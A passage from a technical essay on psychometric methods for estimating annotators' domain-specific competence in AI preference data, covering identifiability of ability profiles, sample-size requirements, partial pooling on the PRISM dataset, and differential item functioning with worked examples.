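In one of Suzuki's examples, three items draw on one ability and two on another. The model has 15 parameters, but the matrix has rank 13, because rotation lowers the rank by one and the ability with only two items lowers it by one more.

Most domains in a preference dataset contain far more than three comparisons, so this condition is easy to meet when annotators are the test takers. It matters more when annotators are the items, as in Cucco and colleagues' study of racist comments, where the two severity scales were based on six and four annotators. A scale based on only two specialists would not meet the condition. Batchelder and Romney's method needs at least three annotators for much the same reason.

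Singularity also affects the choice between one ability and several. Suppose annotators have a single ability and an analyst fits a two-ability model to 100 comparisons. The second ability adds 100 loadings, raising the number of parameters from 200 to 300, but the rank of the Fisher information matrix stays at 200. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) both assume that this matrix has full rank. Suzuki therefore warns that their usual justification doesn't carry over to such models.

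Cross-validation avoids this assumption. The analyst hides some of the answers, fits models with different numbers of abilities to the rest, and picks the one that best predicts the hidden answers. Chen and colleagues tested this in simulations with their joint maximum likelihood method, choosing among three neighbouring numbers each time. With three abilities, it always found the right number. With ten, it made mistakes only in the smallest tests, which had 100 items. In those, it was right in 68% of runs with 1,000 people and 86% with 2,500. Everyone in these simulations answered every item, so preference data would be much less favourable.

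### Worse at law, or harder law comparisons?

Even a perfect Q-matrix doesn't fix the level of ability in each domain. Suppose the Rasch model holds, and let θ_jd be annotator j's ability in domain d. Adding the same constant c to every ability and every difficulty in that domain gives:

(θ_jd + c) − (b_i + c) = θ_jd − b_i

Suppose we have an answer key for every comparison, and two annotators, Ines and Paul, have judged typical comparisons about code and law.

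| | Right on code | Right on law | Law ability minus code ability, if law comparisons are equally hard | The same, if law comparisons are 1 logit harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 80% | 60% | −0.98 | 0.02 |
| Paul | 70% | 70% | 0 | 1 |

The answers fit two accounts equally well. In one, Ines is clearly worse at law than at code, and Paul is equally good at both. In the other, Ines is about equally good at both, and Paul is clearly better at law.

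Comparisons between people survive. Ines is 0.54 logits better than Paul at code and 0.44 worse at law, whichever account is true. A manager who has to divide the work between them can give Ines the code and Paul the law without knowing which domain is harder. (In the two-parameter model, an analyst can also stretch all the abilities in a domain and shrink the discriminations to match. We can then still rank people within law, but we can't compare the size of a gap in law with one in code.)

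The ambiguity matters when the manager is deciding whether to hire lawyers. Lawyers should do better if the annotators lack legal knowledge, but if the law comparisons are mostly near-ties, lawyers will do little better and the money will be wasted.

Models usually set the average ability in each domain to zero, which makes the average annotator equally able in every domain by definition and hides any real differences between domains. A profile with 1 for code and −0.5 for law shows that someone is above the pool's average at code and below it at law, but many annotators in the pool may be good programmers who know no law.

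Gold comparisons don't help here, because they show how often Ines is right about law but not why. Comparisons that draw on both domains don't help either, because each has its own difficulty, which can absorb the constant. The analyst needs something with a known level in both domains, such as anchor items or people of established competence. If qualified lawyers get 95% of the law comparisons right and experienced programmers get 95% of the code comparisons right, near-ties can't explain Ines's 60%. This assumes that the lawyers are as good at law as the programmers are at code, but that is easier to check than the difficulty of thousands of comparisons.

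Some decisions don't require a project to separate ability from difficulty. To decide how far to trust Ines on law, the project only needs to know that she is right about 60% of the law comparisons it collects.

### A shared reward function

Models with a rationality parameter have a multiplicative version of the same ambiguity. An analyst can multiply every β in a domain by c and divide every reward difference in it by c:

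(cβ_jd) × (r1 − r2)/c = β_jd(r1 − r2)

An annotator who picks the better of two legal answers 62% of the time could have a β of 0.5 and be judging answers one point apart, or have a β of 1 and be judging answers half a point apart.

Model III avoids this by using one reward function, with the same feature weights w, for all topics. β multiplies w·z, where z is the difference in features between the two responses. Shrinking the reward differences in law alone would require smaller weights for law than for code, which the model doesn't allow. The only change that leaves β(w·z) unchanged is to multiply every β by the same number and divide all the weights by it.

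This settles the question by assuming that a given difference in features is worth the same number of points in every topic. It also works only if the same features matter in different topics. In the earlier example of the programmer and the nurse, code and medicine had separate weights. An analyst could halve the medical weight and double every medical β without affecting the code comparisons, so the ambiguity would return. It would also return with a reward model flexible enough to scale its rewards by topic.

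The assumption can also make annotators look unreliable when the reward function is wrong. Liu and colleagues derive their features from a language model and acknowledge that the reward estimates will be biased if the features can't represent what people prefer. If the features capture the quality of code well but miss much of what makes a legal answer good, lawyers' choices will follow the fitted reward only loosely, and even excellent lawyers will get a low β for law.

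### The PRISM normalization

In the PRISM experiment, Liu and colleagues set β to 1 on the first of the 22 topics for all 14 groups of annotators, "to ensure identifiability".

One such constraint would have been enough. With a shared reward function whose features matter across topics, only the common scale is ambiguous, and fixing a single β, or making the logarithms of all 308 values sum to zero, would set that scale. The other 13 constraints add the assumption that every group is equally reliable on the first topic.

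Suppose there are two groups and two topics. Group A's true β is 2 on both topics and Group B's is 1 on both, so A is more reliable but neither group has a specialism. The groups judge equal numbers of comparisons, and the better response always leads by one point. On the first topic, A picks the better response 88% of the time and B 73%. The normalization forces the model to predict the same rate for both groups, so the fitted rate is the average, 81%, which corresponds to a reward lead of 1.42 instead of 1. On the second topic, each group's β can vary freely, and the model matches the true rates with values of 2/1.42 for A and 1/1.42 for B.

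| | True β | Estimate with one constraint (logarithms add up to zero) | Estimate with β = 1 on topic 1 for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, topic 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Group A, topic 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.40 |
| Group B, topic 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Group B, topic 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

With one constraint, the estimates preserve the true pattern but on a different scale. With the PRISM normalization, Group A seems to specialise in topic 2 and Group B seems weak at it. If the analyst had numbered the topics in the opposite order, Group A would have seemed to specialise in topic 1. Collecting more data would make these false profiles more precise but would not correct them.

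Fourteen constraints would be a pure convention if every group had its own reward function, because each function would have its own scale and need its own constraint. We could then compare β values across topics within a group, as long as the same features matter in each topic, but not between groups. Liu and colleagues use a single reward function for everyone, so their normalization doesn't match their model.

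How much this distorted the PRISM estimates depends on how much the groups actually differed on the first topic. An analyst could find out by refitting the model with a single constraint and checking whether it predicts held-out choices better. Until someone does this, the estimated profiles are poor evidence about which group is reliable on which topic, although they could still help the algorithm choose questions.

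### Gaps in knowledge and random mistakes

An annotator may do unusually well or badly on a particular comparison for reasons that neither general ability nor difficulty explains. A nurse who is weak on drugs in general may know one drug well. Statisticians call this a rater-by-item interaction, and we can add it to the Rasch model as a separate term u_ij:

log-odds that annotator j is right about item i = θ_j − b_i + u_ij

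If each annotator judges each comparison once, we see only one answer for each annotator-comparison interaction u_ij. Averaging over the possible values of u_ij gives a single probability of being right, and very different distributions of u_ij can give the same probability. Suppose an annotator gets 70 of 100 medical comparisons right. They may know the answer to 70 and hold firm false beliefs about the other 30, or they may have a 70% chance of being right about each. In the first case they need training in specific subjects, while in the second they may need more time or fewer distractions.

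This is an old problem in testing. Classical test theory, the older approach based on total scores, treats a score as a true score plus random error. Chen and colleagues note in their IRT review that one sitting of a test isn't enough to separate the two without further assumptions.

Asking annotators the same questions again shows whether their answers reflect firm beliefs or vary by chance. An annotator with firm beliefs would repeat every answer, while one with a 70% chance of answering a two-option question correctly each time would give the same answer twice only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The repeats should come long enough after the first round that people don't remember their answers.

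Corrections for bias run into a similar limit. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) considers models that estimate an AI judge's biases together with the quality of the answers. Suppose a judge's impression of a response is its quality r plus λ times its length L. Adding c to λ and subtracting cL from the quality of every response changes nothing:

(r − cL) + (λ + c)L = r + λL

From the data alone, we can't tell whether a judge overrates long responses or the long responses in the dataset are better. The paper argues that an analyst who tries to correct for such a bias is only applying the assumption built into the prior distribution. Position bias is an exception because the analyst can show the same two responses in both orders, which changes their position but not their quality.

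The argument also applies to human annotators, except that their choices can be compared because they judge the same responses. If Stella rewards length more than Hana does, their choices show the gap between their λ values, but not whether Stella gives length too much weight or Hana too little.

Estimating a separate ability for each domain can recover part of the interaction. A nurse judges a given comparison only once but may judge 50 medical comparisons, so an analyst can measure how much better or worse the nurse does on medicine as a whole. This requires assuming that the nurse's ability is the same throughout the domain. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that a similar assumption is unavoidable for AI judges. If a judge's accuracy can differ for every model it evaluates, the true ranking of the models generally can't be recovered without correct answers. The paper therefore studies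 judges whose accuracy is the same for every model, or for every model except themselves.

Model III makes a comparable assumption by giving each teacher one β for a whole topic. If a teacher knows contract law but not tax law, more answers about "law" will only give a more precise estimate of their average ability across the two.

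## How many judgments an ability profile needs

Estimating even an annotator's average ability across all of law takes many answers, and how many depends on what else is unknown. In the easiest case, the Rasch model holds and the analyst already knows the correct answer to every comparison and its difficulty, so the annotator's ability is the only unknown.

### The standard error of one ability

Let y_i be 1 if the annotator is right about comparison i and 0 if not, and let p_i = σ(θ − b_i) be the chance of being right. The log-likelihood of all the answers is:

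log L(θ) = Σ [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)]

Its slope is Σ(y_i − p_i), so the best estimate of θ is the value at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. The faster the slope changes around that value, the more precise the estimate. Each answer adds p_i(1 − p_i) to this rate of change, which is the Fisher information, and the standard error is:

SE = 1/√(Σ p_i(1 − p_i))

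An annotator who is right 75% of the time supplies 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875, units of information per answer, so about 59 answers give a standard error of 0.3 logits. This is still a rough measurement, with a 95% interval running from 62% to 84% accuracy. It can distinguish a decent judge from someone who guesses, but can barely tell two decent judges apart. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.42 logits, so a second annotator would need an accuracy of about 87% to be clearly distinguishable from the first.

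At 59 answers per domain, a profile over 22 domains would take about 1,300 answers per person. At a minute each, that is almost 22 hours of work. Halving the error would take four times as many answers.

| Accuracy | Information per answer | Answers for an error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 44 |
| 75% | 0.1875 | 59 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 123 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 234 |

The best annotators are the hardest to place on the logit scale because they make so few mistakes. Giving them harder comparisons would help.

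A guessing floor also raises the number of judgments needed. If the floor is 0.5, someone with 75% accuracy knows the answer half the time and guesses otherwise, and a lucky guess can't be distinguished from knowledge. The information per answer falls to 0.083, so reducing the error to 0.3 requires 133 answers instead of 59.

### What PRISM contains

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 people and asked each to hold six conversations with language models on subjects of their choice. Participants scored up to four responses to each opening prompt with a slider that recorded a number from 1 to 100.

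Liu and colleagues built 42,306 comparisons from these scores, an average of 137 for each of their 308 combinations of annotator group and topic. If all 1,500 people contributed, the average is 28 comparisons per person. Raj could extract ratings for only 1,396 of them, which would raise the average to 30. Spread over 22 topics, either average gives fewer than two comparisons per person on each topic.

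Those 30 comparisons also provide less information than 30 separate answers. Four scores produce six pairs, but if response A outscored B and B outscored C, comparing A with C adds nothing. The dataset has 8,011 conversations, or fewer than six per participant, so a typical person can have covered at most six topics. Later turns would add about 14 pairs per person, but both responses in those turns come from the same model, and Kirk and colleagues found that participants scored them more alike.

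The group estimates are more reliable, though less so than an average of 137 comparisons per combination suggests. If all the comparisons were independent and the accuracy were 75%, the standard error would be 0.2, but 137 comparisons come from only about 26 conversations. Kirk and colleagues sorted only 70% of the opening prompts into the 22 topics. The conversations with sorted prompts could yield at most about 33,600 pairs, so the 42,306 must include unsorted prompts. Without those prompts, the average would be about 96 per combination, and holding out a fifth for testing would leave 77. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that limited data can make the β estimates noisy and that a project may need extra comparisons to calibrate them.

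### Without a key or known difficulties

The figure of 59 assumes a perfect answer key. Suppose instead that the analyst checks an annotator against a key that is right with probability q. The annotator then matches the key with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), which responds less to ability than p does. For an annotator with 75% accuracy, the requirement becomes:

| Source of the key | Accuracy of the key | Answers for an error of 0.3 |
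|---|---|---|
| Expert-confirmed answers | 100% | 59 |
| A good provisional key | 90% | 104 |
| Majority vote of three annotators with 75% accuracy | 84% | 147 |
| One annotator with 75% accuracy | 75% | 296 |

These numbers are optimistic because they assume that the analyst knows how accurate the key is and that the key's mistakes are independent of the annotator's.

Unknown difficulties add a separate cost. Suppose L annotators judge each comparison, and the analyst knows the abilities of all except one. Some of the information in that person's answer now goes into estimating the comparison's difficulty, and what remains for the ability is:

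p(1 − p)(1 − 1/L)

With two labels per comparison, only half the information about ability remains, so the number of answers needed rises from 59 to 119. It is 89 with three labels and 74 with five. A single label gives no information about ability, because the analyst can explain any answer by calling the comparison easy or hard. Most of the InstructGPT data and all of PRISM have only one label per comparison.

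If a project assigns comparisons at random, everyone faces the same difficulty on average, so an analyst with an answer key can estimate each person's ability by counting their right answers. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so the same count could make someone who asked hard questions look like a poor judge.

### Few annotators and many comparisons

In simulation studies of multidimensional IRT, modest samples seem to be enough. *Sample Size Requirements for Estimation of Item Parameters* (Jiang, Wang and Weiss, 2016) simulated questionnaires that measured three traits. Each item measured one trait and had four ordered answer options. The study varied the number of items (30, 90 or 240), the number of people (500 to 2,000) and the correlation between traits (0.2, 0.5 or 0.7), and ran each of the 36 combinations 30 times.

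Five hundred people were usually enough to estimate the discriminations well, with an average correlation of about 0.95 between the estimated and true values. The correlation rose to 0.98 with 1,000 people, and larger samples barely improved it. Jiang and colleagues left out the results for 240 items and 500 people because the standard errors were so large, and they recommend 1,000 people for tests of that length. The correlation between traits made almost no difference.

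*Some recommendations for developing multidimensional computerized adaptive tests for patient-reported outcomes* gives the same two thresholds and adds that the sample should include people at the extremes of each trait. For annotators, that would mean including both specialists and novices. Ikeda (2026), in *A Monte Carlo simulation study of sample size requirements*, points out that recommendations of 1,000 or more people often rest on expert consensus rather than simulation.

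Everyone in the study by Jiang and colleagues answered every item, so each item had at least 500 answers. Preference data has many items and few answers to each. MultiPref, for example, has 227 annotators and 10,461 comparisons, with four labels for each comparison. A two-parameter model would need 20,922 item parameters, which leaves two labels per parameter, not counting the parameters for annotators' abilities.

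An analyst could swap the roles and treat annotators as the items, as Cucco and colleagues did. Thirty annotators who all judged the same 500 comparisons would match the smallest design that worked, or 15,000 labels in total. But choices between two responses carry less information than four-option ratings, and without an answer key the results would not measure competence.

### When more comparisons do not help

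Joint maximum likelihood estimates a difficulty for every comparison alongside all the abilities, and its estimates can be wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose two annotators judge the same comparisons, an analyst knows the correct answers, and one annotator is 1 logit better than the other. Comparisons that both get right or both get wrong don't show which annotator is better. When only one is right, the better annotator is right 73% of the time, whatever the comparison's difficulty.

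For each of these split comparisons, the joint method sets the difficulty halfway between the two abilities. Each ability is then half the gap from the difficulty, so the estimated gap must be 2 logits to fit the 73%. This is twice the true gap, and more comparisons would not correct it, because each one adds another unknown difficulty and only two labels.

Chen and colleagues describe the same failure in its usual form, where the number of people grows while the number of items stays fixed. Psychometricians generally avoid it with marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over a distribution of the more numerous parameters instead of estimating each one. In preference data, those parameters are the difficulties.

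Joint estimation becomes consistent when people and items both grow and the answers are not too sparse. With N people, J items and n answers missing completely at random, Chen and colleagues require:

n ≥ (N + J) ln(NJ)

Under their other conditions, the average squared error in the log-odds is then, with high probability, at most a constant times √((N + J)/n). Their simulations used complete data with 100 to 500 items and 10 or 25 times as many people, and the errors shrank steadily as both numbers rose. The joint method recovered the loadings better than the marginal method in the larger samples, but worse in the smaller ones.

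For a dataset with the dimensions of MultiPref, the condition requires about 157,000 labels, or 15 per comparison. MultiPref has about 42,000, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that joint estimation would work there. It could still work, because the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

### Predicting difficulty from features

A project can avoid estimating thousands of separate difficulties by predicting them from measurable features of the comparison:

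b_i = γ_0 + γ_1 x_i1 + γ_2 x_i2 + …

The features x might be the domain, the length of the prompt, whether the answer involves a calculation, and how similar the two responses are. With ten features, the analyst has to estimate 11 unknowns instead of 10,461. The analyst can then learn something about an annotator even from a comparison with one label, because the labels on similar comparisons show roughly how hard that comparison is.

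Reward models do much the same thing. Liu and colleagues, for example, calculated every reward gap from the same 3,072 features.

The predictions will miss part of the difficulty. If the missed part varies randomly by about 1 logit, all abilities will look about 15% closer to zero, but the order of the annotators will stay the same. Deliberate assignment is a bigger problem. If a manager sends the trickiest medical questions to the nurses, and those questions are 1 logit harder than their features suggest, the nurses' medical ability will look 1 logit too low no matter how many answers they give.

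### Linking annotators who judged different comparisons

Suppose one team judges 1,000 comparisons, another team judges a different 1,000, and nobody judges comparisons from both sets. Each set then has its own arbitrary zero point, as separate domains do, so an analyst can rank people within each team but not across teams. To put everyone on one scale, the project needs a chain of shared comparisons that connects every annotator to every other.

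Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five annotators per output and warn that multiple ratings alone are not sufficient. If the same five people always work together, each output they rate has five ratings, but no shared outputs link their ratings to anyone else's.

Linking can fail in large, professionally run examinations. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* analysed 142,030 marks from a clinical examination for doctors in the UK. The full data were connected, as were three selections of three sittings. Of two selections of two sittings, one was connected and the other split into 19 separate groups. An analysis of a single examination station also failed for lack of links.

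Test designers can plan the links between raters. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* illustrates a systematic link design, in which raters 1 and 2 mark the first examinee, raters 2 and 3 the second, and so on. The paper tests its model on sparse designs as well as on a fully crossed one, where every rater marks every examinee, because fully crossed designs are rarely feasible in real examinations. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* simulates a denser design that cycles through all possible sets of two or more raters. It deletes the ratings that such a design would not collect and measures how well the model links two tests without them, since missing ratings generally make the estimates less accurate.

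Long chains connect raters, but comparisons between raters far apart in a chain are imprecise. If the estimated differences between neighbouring raters have independent errors of 0.3 logits, the estimated difference between the first and fifth raters has an error of 0.6 logits. Varying which raters are paired shortens the chains.

An ability profile needs these links in every domain. A nurse and a programmer who share 50 code comparisons but no medical ones are linked for code only. The simplest solution is to give everyone the same gold comparisons. With 59 comparisons in each of three domains, every annotator would answer 177 questions, but experts would need to establish the answers only once. PRISM has no shared comparisons, so any link between its participants must come from a model's assumptions, such as the shared reward function that Liu and colleagues use.

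### The price of hidden specialisms

A project that doesn't know who specialises in what has to pay for that ignorance in labels. Kim and colleagues calculate the price for their model of worker and task types. They begin with an ideal analyst who knows every accuracy and weights the votes accordingly. To keep the share of wrong labels below α, it is enough to collect this many labels per task:

ln(1/α) / γ, where γ = −ln(2 Σ_w ν_w √(Q_w(1 − Q_w)))

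Here ν_w is the share of workers of type w and Q_w is their accuracy on the task. If task types differ, the hardest one determines how many judgments are needed.

Suppose there are four equally common types of task, and each worker is right 90% of the time on one type and guesses on the rest. By the formula, keeping errors below 5% takes 29 labels per task if the workers are a random mix, and six if every task goes to workers who specialize in its type. An exact calculation gives lower numbers, about 14 and three, but a similar ratio.

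When outsiders only guess, the number of judgments needed grows in proportion to the number of types, d. If outsiders do somewhat better than guessing, it need not grow with d. A plain majority vote does much worse in the first case, where the number of judgments guaranteed to be enough grows with d².

Hidden types increase the number of labels needed in two ways. The first is a logarithmic factor. If outsiders guess, the requirement grows like d ln(d/α) instead of d ln(1/α). At α = 5%, that means about 1.5 times as many labels for four types and twice as many for 22. Kim and colleagues show that approximately correct task labels remove this factor.

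The clustering stage also adds to the number of judgments needed, because every worker must answer the same set of tasks. If all types are equally common and workers guess on tasks outside their specialism, two workers with the same specialism agree unusually often on only one task in d, and each group contains only one worker in d. The number of shared tasks that guarantees correct groups therefore grows with the fourth power of d.

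In one simulation, Kim and colleagues used 60 workers, four types and 200 shared tasks. The shared tasks added 12,000 labels, which averaged less than one per task across all 15,000 tasks. Scaled up to 22 types, the 200 shared tasks would become about 183,000. A guarantee of this kind may require far more shared tasks than an algorithm needs in practice, but the growth rate is a good reason to look for four broad specialisms before 22 narrow ones.

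### Pulling sparse estimates toward the average

Few projects will collect 59 good answers per person in every domain. Partial pooling makes the most of what they have by combining each person's own estimate with the average for a group:

pooled estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × group average

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

The variance τ² describes how much people really differ, and V is the squared standard error of the person's own estimate. A person who has given few answers gets a final estimate close to the group average. As they give more, V shrinks and the final estimate moves until it nearly matches their own.

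Raj applied this to PRISM in a method called PEBS, short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. It has three steps:

1. Train one reward model on everybody's preferences.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line that converts the model's reward into that rater's score, with the rater's own slope and offset.
3. Pull each slope and each offset toward the population average, using the formula above.

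The test covered 1,394 participants with 6 to 144 ratings each. Prediction error is the typical distance between predicted and actual scores on held-out ratings.

| Method | Prediction error (points out of 100) | Change from one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| PEBS | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the improvement comes from giving each rater their own line, but pooling makes this possible with far fewer ratings. Separate lines need about 20 ratings per person to match the common line, while PEBS beats it with five or more. PEBS does worse than the common line at around three ratings, so Raj advises using it only once a rater has five. Based on the variances Raj reports, a rater with 6 ratings keeps about 56% of their own offset, and one with 144 keeps about 97%.

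The gain is smaller in stricter tests. It falls to 7.55% when the method predicts each person's later ratings from earlier ones, and to 5.88% when it predicts the ratings in a whole conversation it hasn't seen. A rival method that groups users by learned prototypes gained 8.13% in that last test. On the harm ratings in PluriHarms, PEBS gained 9.66%. On MultiPref, where annotators choose from five ordered options, a formula that forecasts the gain from pilot data predicted 18%, but the actual gain was 0.47%. Raj attributes the gap to the formula's assumption that differences are normally distributed, which such ratings violate.

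PEBS is good evidence that partial pooling works for annotators who have each made few judgments, but it doesn't measure competence. Pooling only the offsets gives a gain of 7.46%, but an offset is a form of leniency, which cancels out when one person compares two responses. Pooling only the slopes, which are closer to the rationality parameter, gives 0.74%. The share of pairs ranked correctly stays at 68.34%, because a line with a positive slope can't change which of two responses scores higher.

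Pooling toward a demographic group is unlikely to help much. Raj compared the raters' slopes and offsets with six characteristics, including age, region and education. Only gender was detectably related to the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variance. Professional qualifications might predict medical ability much better, but they were not among the six.

### The rare specialist

PEBS improved predictions for 71.9% of raters and worsened them for 28.1%. Raj recommends auditing minority raters when decisions depend on unusual people, because the method pulls raters with few ratings most strongly toward the average.

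Finding specialists is such a decision. Suppose annotators average 70% accuracy on medicine, their abilities have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, and one annotator is right 95% of the time.

| Right answers | Own estimate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 78% |
| 57 of 60 | 95% | 85% |
| 228 of 240 | 95% | 92% |
| 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 94% |

Pooling lowers a specialist's estimate for two reasons. The group average is far below it, and each answer from someone so accurate carries little information, which makes V large and the pull toward the average strong. Pooling in every domain also flattens the whole profile. If an analyst with 20 answers per domain finds that everyone is about equally good at everything, pooling alone may have produced that result.

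Much of the error comes from assuming that accuracy follows a bell curve, under which an annotator this good should almost never occur. Suppose the pool consists of 99 people with 70% accuracy and one with 95%. Someone who gets at least 19 of 20 right has about an even chance of being the specialist, and their expected accuracy is 82%, compared with 78% under the bell curve. A model that allows for a small separate class of experts would shrink their estimated accuracy toward the average less.

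Dropping pooling would be worse for most purposes. In the same pool, an ordinary annotator has an 11% chance of getting at least 17 of 20 right, so about 11 of them would look like experts with 85% accuracy or more. A project can use the pooled estimates to weight votes and still search for the specialist by retesting everyone who scores 17 or higher, which is about 12 people. If each answers 50 more gold comparisons and must get at least 45 right, the specialist has about a 95% chance of passing both rounds, while fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary annotators would pass the second. The two rounds take about 2,600 answers, compared with 7,000 if all 100 people answered all 70 questions.

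## Differential item functioning and raters who judge differently by context

Gold comparisons can identify a specialist only if they measure the same skill in everyone who answers them. Suppose annotators must choose which of two answers gives the right maximum dose of paracetamol. Americans know this drug as acetaminophen, so some American annotators who know the dose will still choose the wrong answer. The comparison is harder for American annotators than for British annotators with equal medical knowledge. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning (DIF).

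DIF is a difference between groups on an item that remains when we compare people of equal ability. If the British annotators simply knew more medicine, they would do better on comparisons about aspirin or insulin as well as the one about paracetamol. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, call a gap in ability like this "impact" rather than DIF. They add that DIF is a reason to review an item's content but doesn't prove the item is unfair.

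### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

Wallin and Huang add two terms to the two-parameter model. For one group, called the reference group, the log-odds of a correct answer to item i are a_iθ + d_i, where d_i is higher for easier items. For the other group, called the focal group, they are:

(a_i + γ_i)θ + d_i + δ_i

If only δ_i differs from zero, the focal group's log-odds change by the same amount at every level of ability, which is uniform DIF. If γ_i differs from zero, the gap depends on ability, which is non-uniform DIF. Here are both kinds for an item with a discrimination of 1 and a d_i of 0:

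| Ability | British | American, uniform DIF (δ = −0.8) | American, non-uniform DIF (γ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 14% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 31% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 55% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 77% | 73% |

We might see the pattern in the non-uniform column if many Americans didn't recognise the drug and guessed. Their accuracy would stay closer to 50% however much medicine they knew, so the comparison would be less useful for telling good judges from bad ones.

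### A worked Mantel–Haenszel test

The Mantel–Haenszel test is a standard way to detect uniform DIF. It sorts people into bands by their score on the other items and compares the groups within each band. In this invented example, 200 British and 200 American annotators have judged the paracetamol comparison and 20 other medical comparisons with known answers.

| Right on the other 20 | British, right on paracetamol | American, right on paracetamol | Odds ratio |
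|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 1.86 |
| 11–15 | 42 of 60 (70%) | 33 of 60 (55%) | 1.91 |
| 16–20 | 36 of 40 (90%) | 81 of 100 (81%) | 2.11 |
| Everyone | 128 of 200 (64%) | 128 of 200 (64%) | 1.00 |

Within every band, the Americans do worse on paracetamol than the British. The Americans in this pool are better at medicine, however, so the two groups are equally accurate overall, and a manager who looked only at the bottom row would miss the difference.

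To combine the bands, we multiply the number of British annotators who were right in each band by the number of Americans who were wrong, then divide by the size of the band. The results add up to 23.6. Doing the same for British annotators who were wrong and Americans who were right gives 12.3. The ratio is about 1.93, so at equal scores the British odds of being right are nearly twice the American odds. The test statistic is 6.5, and a value at least that high would occur only about 1% of the time if there were no DIF.

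With enough people, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so analysts also classify its size. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) describes the Educational Testing Service's scale, which multiplies the logarithm of the odds ratio by −2.35. Absolute values below 1 are negligible, those from 1 to 1.5 are moderate and higher values are large. The paracetamol comparison scores −1.54, just inside the large category. At the −1.5 boundary, a focal group would have a 35% chance of success if the reference group had a 50% chance.

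Logistic regression can detect both kinds of DIF. With G equal to 0 for British annotators and 1 for Americans, the model is:

log-odds of a correct answer = β0 + β1θ + β2G + β3θG

In practice, analysts use a score on the other items in place of θ. A nonzero β2 indicates uniform DIF, and a nonzero β3 indicates non-uniform DIF. With the three bands in place of θ, β2 in the example is about −0.66. The Mantel–Haenszel test can miss non-uniform DIF, because a British advantage in one band may cancel an American advantage in another.

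Ordinary preference data can't support a test like this on a single comparison. The example used 400 judgments of one comparison and an answer key for all 21 comparisons, whereas MultiPref has four judgments per comparison and no key. A project could instead test a class of comparisons, such as those that use British drug names. If ten people judged each of 40 such comparisons, the project would again have 400 judgments, but it would have to assume that the names cause about the same difficulty in all 40.

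### Anchor items

The test matched people on 20 other comparisons, so it assumed that those 20 were free of DIF. Items used for this matching are called anchors. If the anchors are harder for one group, the results will be wrong, and the error may not be detectable from the answers alone.

The reason is another ambiguity of the kind that affects domain abilities. Adding c to the ability of everyone in the focal group and subtracting a_i c from each δ_i changes nothing:

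a_i(θ + c) + d_i + (δ_i − a_i c) = a_iθ + d_i + δ_i

Wallin and Huang give an example with five Rasch items, where a positive number means that an item is easier for the focal group:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Change in the group's average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True DIF | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | – |
| Estimated DIF, with item 5 as the anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |

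Both rows predict the same answers. An analyst who wrongly chose item 5 as the anchor would flag the three fair items and overestimate the group's ability by 0.8 logits.

The analysis therefore can't detect a bias shared by every item. If all 21 medical comparisons used British drug names, and this made each one 0.8 logits harder for Americans, the analysis would show no DIF and would attribute the difference to lower medical ability among Americans. The manager might then stop sending them medical questions, when a short list of drug names would have solved the problem.

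Some methods identify the anchors from the data. In *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) choose the shift that minimizes the total size of the DIF effects. In the five-item example, this means subtracting the median effect, which is 0, so the method finds the true values. They prove that the method works for Rasch items whenever more than half are free of DIF.

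That assumption is reasonable for a school exam whose questions specialists have already reviewed, but preference prompts come from users, and nobody has screened them. If three of five medical comparisons used British names, the median effect would be −0.8. The method would treat those three as normal, flag the two neutral comparisons as unusually easy for Americans, and lower the Americans' estimated medical ability by 0.8.

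Differences between items are safer because, under the Rasch model, they don't depend on the choice of anchors. For example, we can establish that the paracetamol comparison is harder relative to the aspirin comparison for Americans than for the British. We can't tell from the answers alone which of the two comparisons works differently for the two groups, but a person who reads the comparisons can, which is a good reason to choose anchors by content.

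### DIF as a sign of a missing ability

Ackerman and Ma (2024), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, explain DIF in a way that connects it to domain expertise. Some mathematics questions are story problems, which also require reading. If two groups of pupils are equally good at mathematics but one reads better, that group will do better on the story problems, and an analyst who models only mathematical ability will see DIF.

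On this account, DIF occurs only when an item draws on a second skill and the groups differ in that skill among people who are equal in the first.

Suppose a test of coding skill includes some dose calculators, and annotators with nursing training average 1.5 logits more medical ability than other annotators who code equally well. The loadings used earlier give medicine a weight of 1 on dose calculators and 0.2 on code fixes. At equal coding skill, the nurses' log-odds of a correct answer will therefore be about 1.5 higher on dose calculators but only about 0.3 higher on code fixes. If equally skilled coders without nursing training get half of the dose calculators right, the nurses will get about 80% right. This pattern of DIF would lead an analyst who had never thought of medicine to the missing domain.

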